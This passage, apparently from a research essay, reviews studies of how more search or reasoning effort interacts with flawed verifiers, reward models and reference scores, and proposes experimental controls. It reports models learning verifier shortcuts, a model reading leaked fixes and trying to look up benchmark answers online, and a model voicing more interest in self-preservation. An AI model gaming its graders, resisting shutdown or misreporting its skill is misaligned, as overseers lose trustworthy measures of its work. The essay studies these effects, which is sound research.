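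A researcher could test these explanations by giving the frozen model two finished answers, a rule marked as failing on the examples and a list that fits them, and asking it to submit one. If the model chose the list equally often at every effort setting, effort would affect only whether it reached that choice, and its preference would be constant. If it chose the list mainly at high effort, the setting would have changed its preference.

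To study where the habit comes from, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the renaming check. In the model trained with the simple verifier, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The simple verifier's score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed near zero in the model trained with the renaming check.

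This comparison shows that a model can learn the shortcut from training with a faulty verifier, at least in one pair of runs. It does not show how extra reasoning affects a finished model, because training changed the weights. A natural next step is to freeze both trained copies and vary how long each one reasons. If shortcuts increased only in the copy trained with the simple verifier, the reasoning skills the copies share could not fully explain the increase.

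The paper's wider comparison is weaker evidence. Models without this kind of training used no shortcuts, but two of the Olmo 3 models that had it also used none. Olmo 3.1, which had longer training of the same kind, used 13 shortcuts. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

### Looking up the answer

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in strategy in a more realistic setting. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to fix problems in real software projects. In the original version of the benchmark, a project's history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort.

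The researchers then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. At extra-high effort, it solved 77.3% of tasks in the original environment and 59.1% in the corrected one, so part of its apparent skill probably came from finding existing answers.

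Whether this is an error in the objective depends on what the user wanted. Someone who needs working software may be happy for the model to find an existing fix, while a benchmark designer wants to know whether it can write one. The comparison is also less direct than the one with the trains, because Helff and colleagues checked the same answer twice, while Sun and colleagues reran the model in a different environment. The model might have spent its effort differently if the original fix had been unavailable from the start.

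The study shows that raising the effort setting changes more than the amount of search, because models also spent a larger share of their work checking their own results. A researcher who raises the setting and sees worse behaviour has therefore changed the model's strategy as well as the optimization pressure.

### Effort settings are an imperfect dial

Developers implement effort settings in different ways. Sun and colleagues list models that learned to follow a keyword, models whose software cuts off the reasoning at a limit, and models whose training penalized them for exceeding a budget. The same setting, such as "high", can therefore be a different intervention in different models.

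The effort setting sometimes hardly changes how much a model reasons. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six kinds of reasoning task. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort. The differences were larger on some of the harder tasks but still modest. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting puts an upper limit on reasoning, while training determines how much a model reasons within that limit.

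Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort was unnecessary, and found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For their models, the setting acted more like a multiplier on cost than a limit on it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right.

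Turning reasoning off does not always reduce the total work either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, runs averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

Experimenters should record how many tokens and actions a model used at each setting, but they should compare results by the setting they assigned. If they sort the answers by length instead, they no longer control which answers are long, and a model may write more because it is struggling.

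### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one, the model has to work out how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes an irrelevant riddle about a 61% probability that the fruits are particular varieties.

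When the researchers asked for more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant computer code in place of the riddle, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 started with lower accuracy, but its accuracy stayed fairly stable with the riddles and rose with the code.

The researchers also let the models decide how long to reason, then ranked five answers to each question by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest 30%. But this decline did not appear when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Perhaps R1 wrote more because it was already confused. The evidence that reasoning itself did harm is stronger for Claude Opus 4, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the budget.

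It is unclear whether these declines reflect errors in an objective. In the reasoning traces, models get distracted by irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then return to the details. Nothing suggests that they were pursuing a goal other than the right answer, and there is no proxy score to show that they were succeeding at something else.

Another task comes closer to showing a specific error that grows. The models had to predict students' grades from information about their lives, and with longer reasoning they relied more on plausible but misleading features. A few worked examples largely corrected this. In a separate set of safety questions, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. The longer reasoning could have revealed an existing preference or produced a new one.

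Inverse scaling is not the general rule. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning, and they designed their own tasks to find cases where it fell.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If longer reasoning magnifies an error in a model's objective, its mistakes should become more consistent, or at least move further in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent in this way. They had models answer the same questions many times and divided the error into two parts:

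error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model's answers average 13 with a standard deviation of 4. Bias² is 9 and variance is 16, so error-incoherence is 16/(9 + 16), or 0.64.

"The Hot Mess of AI" tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. When questions were grouped by how long a model usually reasoned about them, the groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence, which is the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias. The paper suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

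Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the difference in consistency may come from difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. To control for this, they divided the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were still much less consistent, although about as accurate.

This control holds the question fixed, but it does not establish that length is the cause. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one can support any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whatever the model's aims. Uncertainty could also make a model both reason for longer and answer inconsistently.

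When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly instead of rising for every model except Sonnet 4. This comparison is more relevant to optimization pressure because the researchers chose the amount of reasoning. In a summary of the work, they write that natural variation in reasoning length had a much larger effect than the budget did.

Even a real rise in error-incoherence would not rule out amplification. Suppose that longer reasoning moved the average answer in the example from 13 to 14 and doubled the standard deviation to 8. Bias² would rise from 9 to 16, so the consistent error would be larger. But variance would rise proportionally more, from 16 to 64, so error-incoherence would also rise, from 0.64 to 0.80. A study of amplification needs to report bias as well as this ratio.

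The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly argues that the paper's measure of coherence reveals little about whether a system could pursue a harmful goal. A highly capable system with a tiny error that is mostly variance would count as very incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A reply from the paper's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

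The tasks also limit what we can learn from the study about faulty objectives. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what the designers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks but worry that it would dominate where designers specify the objective badly. The train puzzles are such a case. A model trained with the simple verifier learned a consistent shortcut, an error of the kind the Hot Mess tasks mostly left out.

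### Do agents search for flaws in their own values?

Even with a clean way to vary reasoning, results from external evaluators might not carry over to objectives inside a network. Alex Turner gives a reason in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), which criticizes designs where one part of a system proposes plans solely to get a high score from a grader. A plan that exploits the grader's errors serves that purpose as well as a good plan does. A more capable proposer is better at finding such plans, and Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that would withstand this.

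Turner argues that agents need not work this way, and illustrates the difference with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. As the children become more intelligent, the first has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother, such as a persuasive speech. The second also judges his plans, but he has no reason to look for plans that would fool his own judgement, because fooling himself would not get any work done.

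In this argument, the danger comes from making the grader's output the goal and from searching so widely that the highest score is likely to be a mistake. In the discussion below the essay, Turner writes that agents probably cannot avoid planning itself and do not need to. For example, a person who compares three plans for the month may misjudge them and choose badly, but the error will usually be small.

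Best-of-N is close to the design Turner criticizes, because it selects only by score. The Sokoban network instead grows paths from boxes and targets and lets neighbouring paths compete, so it never searches a huge set of arbitrary plans for the one that produces the highest activation. A reversal under best-of-N is therefore weak evidence about what more thinking would do to this network.

The argument offers less protection against a wrong goal. If the second child had learned to value looking busy, greater intelligence would make him better at looking busy, without his having to fool himself. Similarly, more thinking could lower the reference score of the Sokoban network that prefers bordered tiles, because the network would carry out its plans more competently, even if it never misjudged one. An agent with flawed values may also come across a plan that it wrongly rates highly, and it can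 avoid this mistake only if it recognizes it.

Extending the results from external evaluators to a particular network therefore requires evidence about how that network makes its choices, which its design alone cannot settle. The models in the train puzzles had no grader to consult while answering, but some still wrote answers that suited a faulty one. They may have been aiming at a high grade, or they may have kept a habit that had earned high grades in training. If it is only a habit, more reasoning need not make the shortcuts more extreme, whereas a model that aims at the grade could use the extra reasoning to look for new shortcuts.

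## Ruling out capability gains, noise and distribution shift

An error in the objective is only one possible reason for results to get worse as search gets stronger. The search procedure may work badly at large budgets, random noise in the scores may distort its selections, or it may produce outputs unlike any in the evaluator's training data. Better search can also hide an error in the objective by keeping the reference score rising while the evaluator's choices get worse. Finding out first where the error enters helps separate these explanations.

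### Where the gap comes from

Let the evaluator's error on an output be its proxy score minus its reference score. At any budget,

gap = starting error + generation error + selection error.

- Starting error is the average error on ordinary outputs, before any search.
- Generation error is the change in average error that occurs because the search generates different candidates.
- Selection error is the average error on the chosen outputs minus the average error on all the candidates.

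Suppose an evaluator overrates ordinary answers by 0.1 points on average. At a large budget, it overrates the average candidate by 0.3 points and the chosen answer by 0.9. The 0.9-point gap then consists of the original 0.1, another 0.2 for the average candidate, and another 0.6, or two thirds of the total, from choosing among the candidates. Researchers can measure all three parts if they use the reference to grade one random candidate per prompt as well as the chosen one.

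Best-of-N with a frozen model has no generation error, because the candidates come from the same distribution at every N. Gradient ascent on a single design ends with only one candidate, so it has no selection error and any growth in the gap is generation error. Planners have both kinds of error, and part of their generation error comes from earlier selection, because the evaluator's scores determine which partial outputs the planner extends.

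Wahi suggests also reporting the gap minus the starting error, to distinguish amplification from miscalibration that was there from the start. But a large starting error can also do great harm, as Wahi shows with a numerical example in which two evaluators score a model's five possible outputs.

| Output | Frequency | True value | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
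| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without search, the average true value is 0.31. Evaluator A overrates only rare outputs, and its error before search is about −0.01. Best-of-N with A raises the true value to 0.67 at N = 10, then lowers it to 0.10 at N = 1,000. Evaluator B overrates the most common output, and its error before search is 0.44. Best-of-N with B lowers the true value to 0.05 by N = 4. Both errors approach 0.90 as N grows, but almost half of B's error was present before search.

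Averages over many prompts can also mislead, because best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a correction that nearly removed reward models' preference for long answers, as measured across all prompts pooled together. But within individual mathematics problems, the average link between length and score grew from 0.076 to 0.096, and best-of-N accuracy fell from 62.06% to 61.20%. Researchers should therefore measure selection error within prompts.

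### The search's skill and the evaluator's errors

More search can hide an evaluator's mistakes by finding more good candidates. It can also make an agent better at pursuing a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that behaves well only until it finds a complicated strategy for pursuing such a goal. Its behavior then gets worse because its search has improved, even though its objective is no more wrong than before.

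Running the same search at the same budgets, but using the trusted reference to select results, controls for both problems. If results improve with the reference and decline with the learned evaluator, the evaluator caused the decline. If they decline with both, the search procedure caused it, as in the artificial games where more simulations led to worse moves even with a perfect evaluator. Khattar and colleagues used a perfect verifier as this control for their robot.

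A growing gap between the two curves does not by itself show that the evaluator is choosing worse. In the earlier pure-noise example, where the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for error, the average gains in true quality are as follows.

| N | Reference chooses | Evaluator chooses | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 89% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 89% |

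The shortfall grows from 0.16 to 0.34, but the evaluator always captures the same share of the possible gain, equal to the correlation between its scores and true quality. A falling share is therefore better evidence of an effect beyond noise than a growing shortfall is, at least when quality and noise are roughly normally distributed. When answers are simply right or wrong, the share can change even with pure noise, so a researcher would have to simulate the change expected from noise alone.

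This control breaks the rule that the reference never chooses outputs. If the reference is noisy, its scores for the outputs it chooses will be too high on average, so a second reference should grade them. An exact checker avoids this problem, and the control then only requires counting how often at least one candidate was right.

Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) made this count on the GSM8K word problems in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*. Their generator was Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that starts with every position masked and fills them in over 128 steps. A single sample was correct about 43% of the time. The verifier had learned to score finished answers.

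| Samples | At least one is right | Verifier picks a right one | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.05% | 75.13% | 84% |
| 32 | 91.13% | 82.71% | 82% |

The verifier captured nearly the same share of the possible gain with 32 samples as with 8. The share of problems where it missed a correct answer among the samples rose from 5.9% to 8.4%, but that rise does not by itself show that more search made the verifier less reliable.

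The control is harder to run when the objective is inside a trained network, because researchers can't swap that objective for another. The closest substitute is to train a second copy on the exact reward, as Arunkumar and colleagues did. Their two exact-reward runs ended 0.067 apart, a gap as large as much of the damage they measured in their replications, so one control run is not enough.

Experiments that compare generators of different ability should run the control for each generator. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same gap with both model sizes, but the larger model had less to gain from search.

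Practical limits can also make a capable system look worse than it is. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited several ways of training Qwen3-8B on generated solutions in *Phantom Gains*. A fixed limit on answer length cut off some answers, which made the most effective method appear the most destructive. Raising a model's reasoning effort could cause the same problem, so experimenters should record how many answers hit the limit at each setting.

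### Random error and fixed error

Some of an evaluator's error varies each time it scores the same output, and some is fixed. Averaging repeated scores reduces the varying error but not the fixed error. If 100 answers are equally good and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer is overrated by 2.51 on average. If the evaluator scores each answer 16 times and the search uses the averages, this drops to 0.63.

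Scoring the same text repeatedly is useful when a language model samples its verdicts, but it normally doesn't help with a reward model, which gives the same score every time. Even systems that seem deterministic can vary, though. Xu and colleagues ran a model twice on the same 200 problems, always choosing the most probable next token. Between runs, its answers changed between right and wrong on 16 problems when the server handled 64 requests together, and on 4 when it handled one at a time.

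Even an evaluator's repeatable errors may be accidents of one training run. To check, researchers can train a second evaluator on the same data from a new random seed and have it score the outputs that the original chose. Suppose these outputs get an average score of 2.0 from the original evaluator, 1.5 from the new one and 1.2 from the reference, all on one scale. Then, of the 0.8 gap between the original and the reference, 0.5 is specific to the original network and 0.3 is error that both evaluators share, probably because of their common data or design. Both kinds of error affect anyone who deploys the original evaluator, but only the shared error is evidence that this way of training produces a particular flaw.

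Shuffling the evaluator's scores tests the experimental procedure for faults. For each prompt, the researcher randomly reassigns the scores among the candidates and repeats the selection. The proxy curve stays the same, while the expected reference curve is flat at its N = 1 level. If the reference curve averaged over many shuffles differs from this, the procedure has a fault, perhaps in how it breaks ties or handles failed answers. The shuffles also show how large a drop from the peak can appear by chance when the true curve is flat.

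Another control is to change what the evaluator reads. Gui and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Tulu 3, rank 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it read both question and answer, accuracy did not fall reliably as N grew. When it read only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. The absence of the question does not explain this fall on its own. When the researchers hid the question's text but kept its place in the conversation, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. When they substituted the wrong question, it fell by 1.0 points, also within the margin. The unfamiliar format of an answer without a question was probably part of the cause.

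Researchers can also add a known amount of noise and measure its effect. When Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier misread at random 5% of the time, training ended with a true reward of 0.821, compared with 0.641 at 30%. In an earlier version of their training program, which did not limit the size of each update, true reward collapsed to 0.083 with 15% noise. A noise control must therefore use the same search or training procedure as the main experiment.

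Noise matters even more when a study counts individual successes and failures. Xu and colleagues examined a measure of new ability that counts problems a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. When they applied it to two evaluations of the same untrained model, 7 of 25 unsolved problems appeared to be newly solved. Each of the seven had only one success, so requiring two would have excluded them all, but this stricter measure still had a false-positive rate of 5.8% across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model. Anyone counting the answers that search "spoils" should likewise compare several pairs of runs at the same N.

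### Selection noise over many rounds

The final control is measuring results on data that played no part in selection. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show what can happen without it. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages by topic. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop tested them on a small selection set and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang separately measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

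The selection set stayed the same throughout a run, so it acted as a frozen evaluator. Its error began as sampling noise, since an accuracy of 50% measured on 16 questions has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Reusing the questions makes that error constant, so an instruction that happens to suit them will get the same inflated score in every round.

In the main study, which was planned in advance, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The excess built up over the first few rounds but did not keep growing at that rate, because each new version had to beat one whose score already included some luck. With 16 questions, when a new version replaced one that the loop had already selected, the selection score overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average. A model of fresh noise predicted 9.7 points.

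Noise can cause a real decline in a loop like this, even though independent noise cannot push best-of-N below its N = 1 level. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of proposals improved on the current version. Suppose that every proposal lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the test, and that the loop tests one proposal per round on fresh questions. About 16% of proposals would still score higher than the current version by chance, so the loop would accept about three over 20 rounds. Their measured gain would average about half a standard error, despite the true loss of a full one.

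The evidence for such a decline in practice is weak. Accuracy fell in an exploratory set of three runs on the banking task, but eight new runs ended only 0.6 points below the start, which could be chance. On a question-sorting task, held-out accuracy rose considerably even with 16 questions. The robust finding is that the loops overstated their progress. GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, did too. When it started from a prompt program it had already optimized, its 16-question validation scores implied gains of 25 points on both tasks tested, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

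Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve the final results. A small audit, which scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, removed the average overstatement of the gain and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still too large to detect a gain of a few points.

Setting data aside for measurement leaves less for choosing. In simulated business experiments, Berman and colleagues found that choosing on one part of the data and measuring on another worked best when the options were similar. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate was best because there was little selection bias to remove. Gui and colleagues used this kind of split to limit N, setting the limit on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half, for 65 combinations of task and reward model. Accuracy was 0.9 points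 higher overall than with a fixed N = 32, and 9.2 points higher in the six combinations where the top-ranked answers were worse than average.

### A fixed pool or generated candidates

To test for distribution shift, researchers can use one frozen evaluator both to rank a fixed pool of ordinary outputs and to guide the generation of new ones. Zhan and colleagues did this with a scorer trained on Dream-7B's partly finished answers. In the guided version, the model developed eight copies of an answer for 64 steps, kept the highest-scoring one, made eight copies of it and repeated the process.

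| Test | Scorer ranks finished samples | Same scorer guides generation | Finished-answer verifier ranks samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 42.84% | 65.18% | 75.13% |
| MATH (harder problems) | 20.80% | 20.80% | 30.65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.47% | 50.88% | 63.04% |

The programming result is the clearest evidence of harm from guidance. The scorer was as good as the specialized verifier at judging finished programs, so the loss of nearly 15 points came from using it earlier, to guide the search. On GSM8K, the same scorer did much better as a guide than as a final judge. Guiding search with a scorer is therefore not always riskier than using it only to judge finished candidates, even when the scorer and generator stay the same.

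With guidance, the eight final candidates on GSM8K included a right answer for 67.30% of problems, compared with 81.05% for independent samples. The guided candidates contained 1.75 different answers on average, compared with 4.31 for independent samples. In 37% of cases, keeping only the top-scored copy at a middle stage of generation discarded every copy that would have led to a right answer. Keeping four copies reduced this to 10%.

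The scorer was unreliable on early drafts because they are hard to judge. Distribution shift does not explain this, since the scorer had trained on partly finished answers from the same model at the same stages. Given one draft that led to a right answer and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 77% of the time when almost all of the text was visible, but only 54% when almost all was hidden. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), the scorer was less reliable deeper into a solution and also under distribution shift, on kinds of problem absent from its training. Guided tree search did not beat best-of-N in that paper, although it used more compute.

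Small errors can also accumulate even if each one stays the same size. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and the aim is to produce only strings without c, each equally often. The verifier is perfect except that it overrates any partial string ending in a by a small fraction, say 10%. If it guides every letter, a appears 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The table shows the resulting error, measured as the share of probability on the wrong strings.

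| Length of string | Verifier guides every letter | Verifier judges only finished strings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2.4% |

The verifier is equally accurate at every length, so unfamiliar inputs do not contribute to the error. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error need not accumulate if the verifier's scores are consistent, meaning exactly right for some slightly different goal. They also propose a search that sometimes deletes letters it has already written, so later scores can correct earlier ones.

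### Is distribution shift a confound?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if an evaluator's average error on test data is low enough, a system optimized against it cannot do much worse than the best possible one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which the optimized system can do very badly.

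Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers equally often, the best worth 1 and the worst worth 0. An evaluator that is exact except for scoring the worst answer at 1.1 has an average error of 0.0011, yet full optimization always returns that answer. If the average error were below 0.001, the worst answer could not outscore the best. But if the worst answer appears once in a million outputs, the average error must be about a thousand times smaller to guarantee this. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes movement away from the original model. They name distribution shift as the main source of the mismatch between low average error and poor results after optimization.

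On this view, distribution shift is how small errors grow, so an experiment that removed the shift would remove the effect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly describes overoptimization as a kind of distribution shift, in which a reward model trained on one model's outputs has to score a policy whose outputs become less and less like them. Periodically retraining the reward model, with more weight on the answers the current policy favours, gave significantly better results than standard methods.

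Shift is arguably a confound because it changes how a failure should be interpreted. If search reaches outputs that the evaluator has never seen, the evaluator may fail only because it had no data on them. More data might fix that, and the failure would reveal little about the preferences the evaluator had learned. Wahi takes a middle position, treating shift as one of several sources of growing error. Evaluator B in the five-output example supports this, since its error is on the output it would have seen most often.

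Much of the disagreement comes from using "distribution shift" for two different changes. Search can generate new kinds of candidates, or it can pick rare ones from the usual range. Fluri and colleagues' result covers both. To test whether selection alone magnifies an error, an experiment should use a fixed pool, which excludes new kinds of candidates. It cannot also keep the distribution of chosen outputs fixed, because optimization pressure works by changing that distribution. When search generates new kinds of candidates, retraining a copy of the evaluator with reference scores for some of them would show whether the failure came from missing data. Pessimistic methods from offline reinforcement learning, which lower the scores of unfamiliar inputs, offer a less direct test that takes fewer resources.

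Testing an evaluator on ordinary data can miss errors that search will find. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a game simulator that a language model wrote for a planner to use. Tests on 2,000 randomly played games found no errors in 8,156 checks. When a game played by a planner replaced one of the random games, the tests found four errors in 8,190 checks.

### A complete design

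An experiment that separates all these explanations has to vary the evaluator, the budget and the source of candidates independently. It would use five evaluators, of which three are learned from different seeds, one is the trusted reference, and one has shuffled scores. Testing each evaluator at five budgets, on both a fixed pool and guided generation, would make 50 conditions. The fixed-pool half needs only one set of graded answers, which can be reused for every budget and evaluator.

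The table shows how each explanation would typically affect the reference score as the budget grows.

| Explanation | Learned evaluator, fixed pool | Learned evaluator, guided generation | Reference chooses in guided generation | Evaluators from new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search procedure fails at large budgets | Rises | Falls | Falls | Same fall |
| Random noise | Rises by a steady share of the possible gain | Usually rises, but less | Rises | Do not confirm each other's high scores |
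| Unfamiliar outputs | Rises | Falls, and even random candidates are overrated | Rises | May share the fall, but a copy retrained on searched outputs does not |
| A systematic error about ordinary outputs | Falls, or captures a shrinking share | Falls | Rises | Share the same named error |

Several explanations may be true at once, and then the size of each difference matters more than its direction. If performance falls by 2 points with a fixed pool and by 10 with guided generation, selection among ordinary outputs probably accounts for only a small part of the harm.

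The range of budgets should depend on how rare the suspected error is. Gui and colleagues show that results at budget N depend mainly on the top 1/N of the evaluator's ranking. An error confined to the top 0.01% can change accuracy at N = 100 by at most one percentage point, so a sweep that stops there would almost certainly miss it. N has to be about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including an answer that the model produces once in 1,000 tries. A rising curve doesn't show what happens at budgets larger than the pool. For gradient methods, a sensible upper limit is the point where the proxy score stops rising.

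The number of prompts depends on how often the result changes between two budgets. If a fraction q of prompts changes between right and wrong, and accuracy falls by d, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% level needs about

7.84 × (q − d²) / d²

prompts. A fall of 3 points with 20% of prompts changing requires about 1,700, and with 5% changing about 430. A small pilot can estimate q. The researchers should name the two budgets they will compare before seeing the main results, or split the prompts, as before, to avoid the optimizer's curse.

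If a claim is about a method of training evaluators, testing on more prompts cannot make up for having too few evaluators. Suppose each evaluator the method produces is equally likely to show a rise or a fall. Three evaluators would all show a fall one time in eight, and eight evaluators would all do so one time in 256.
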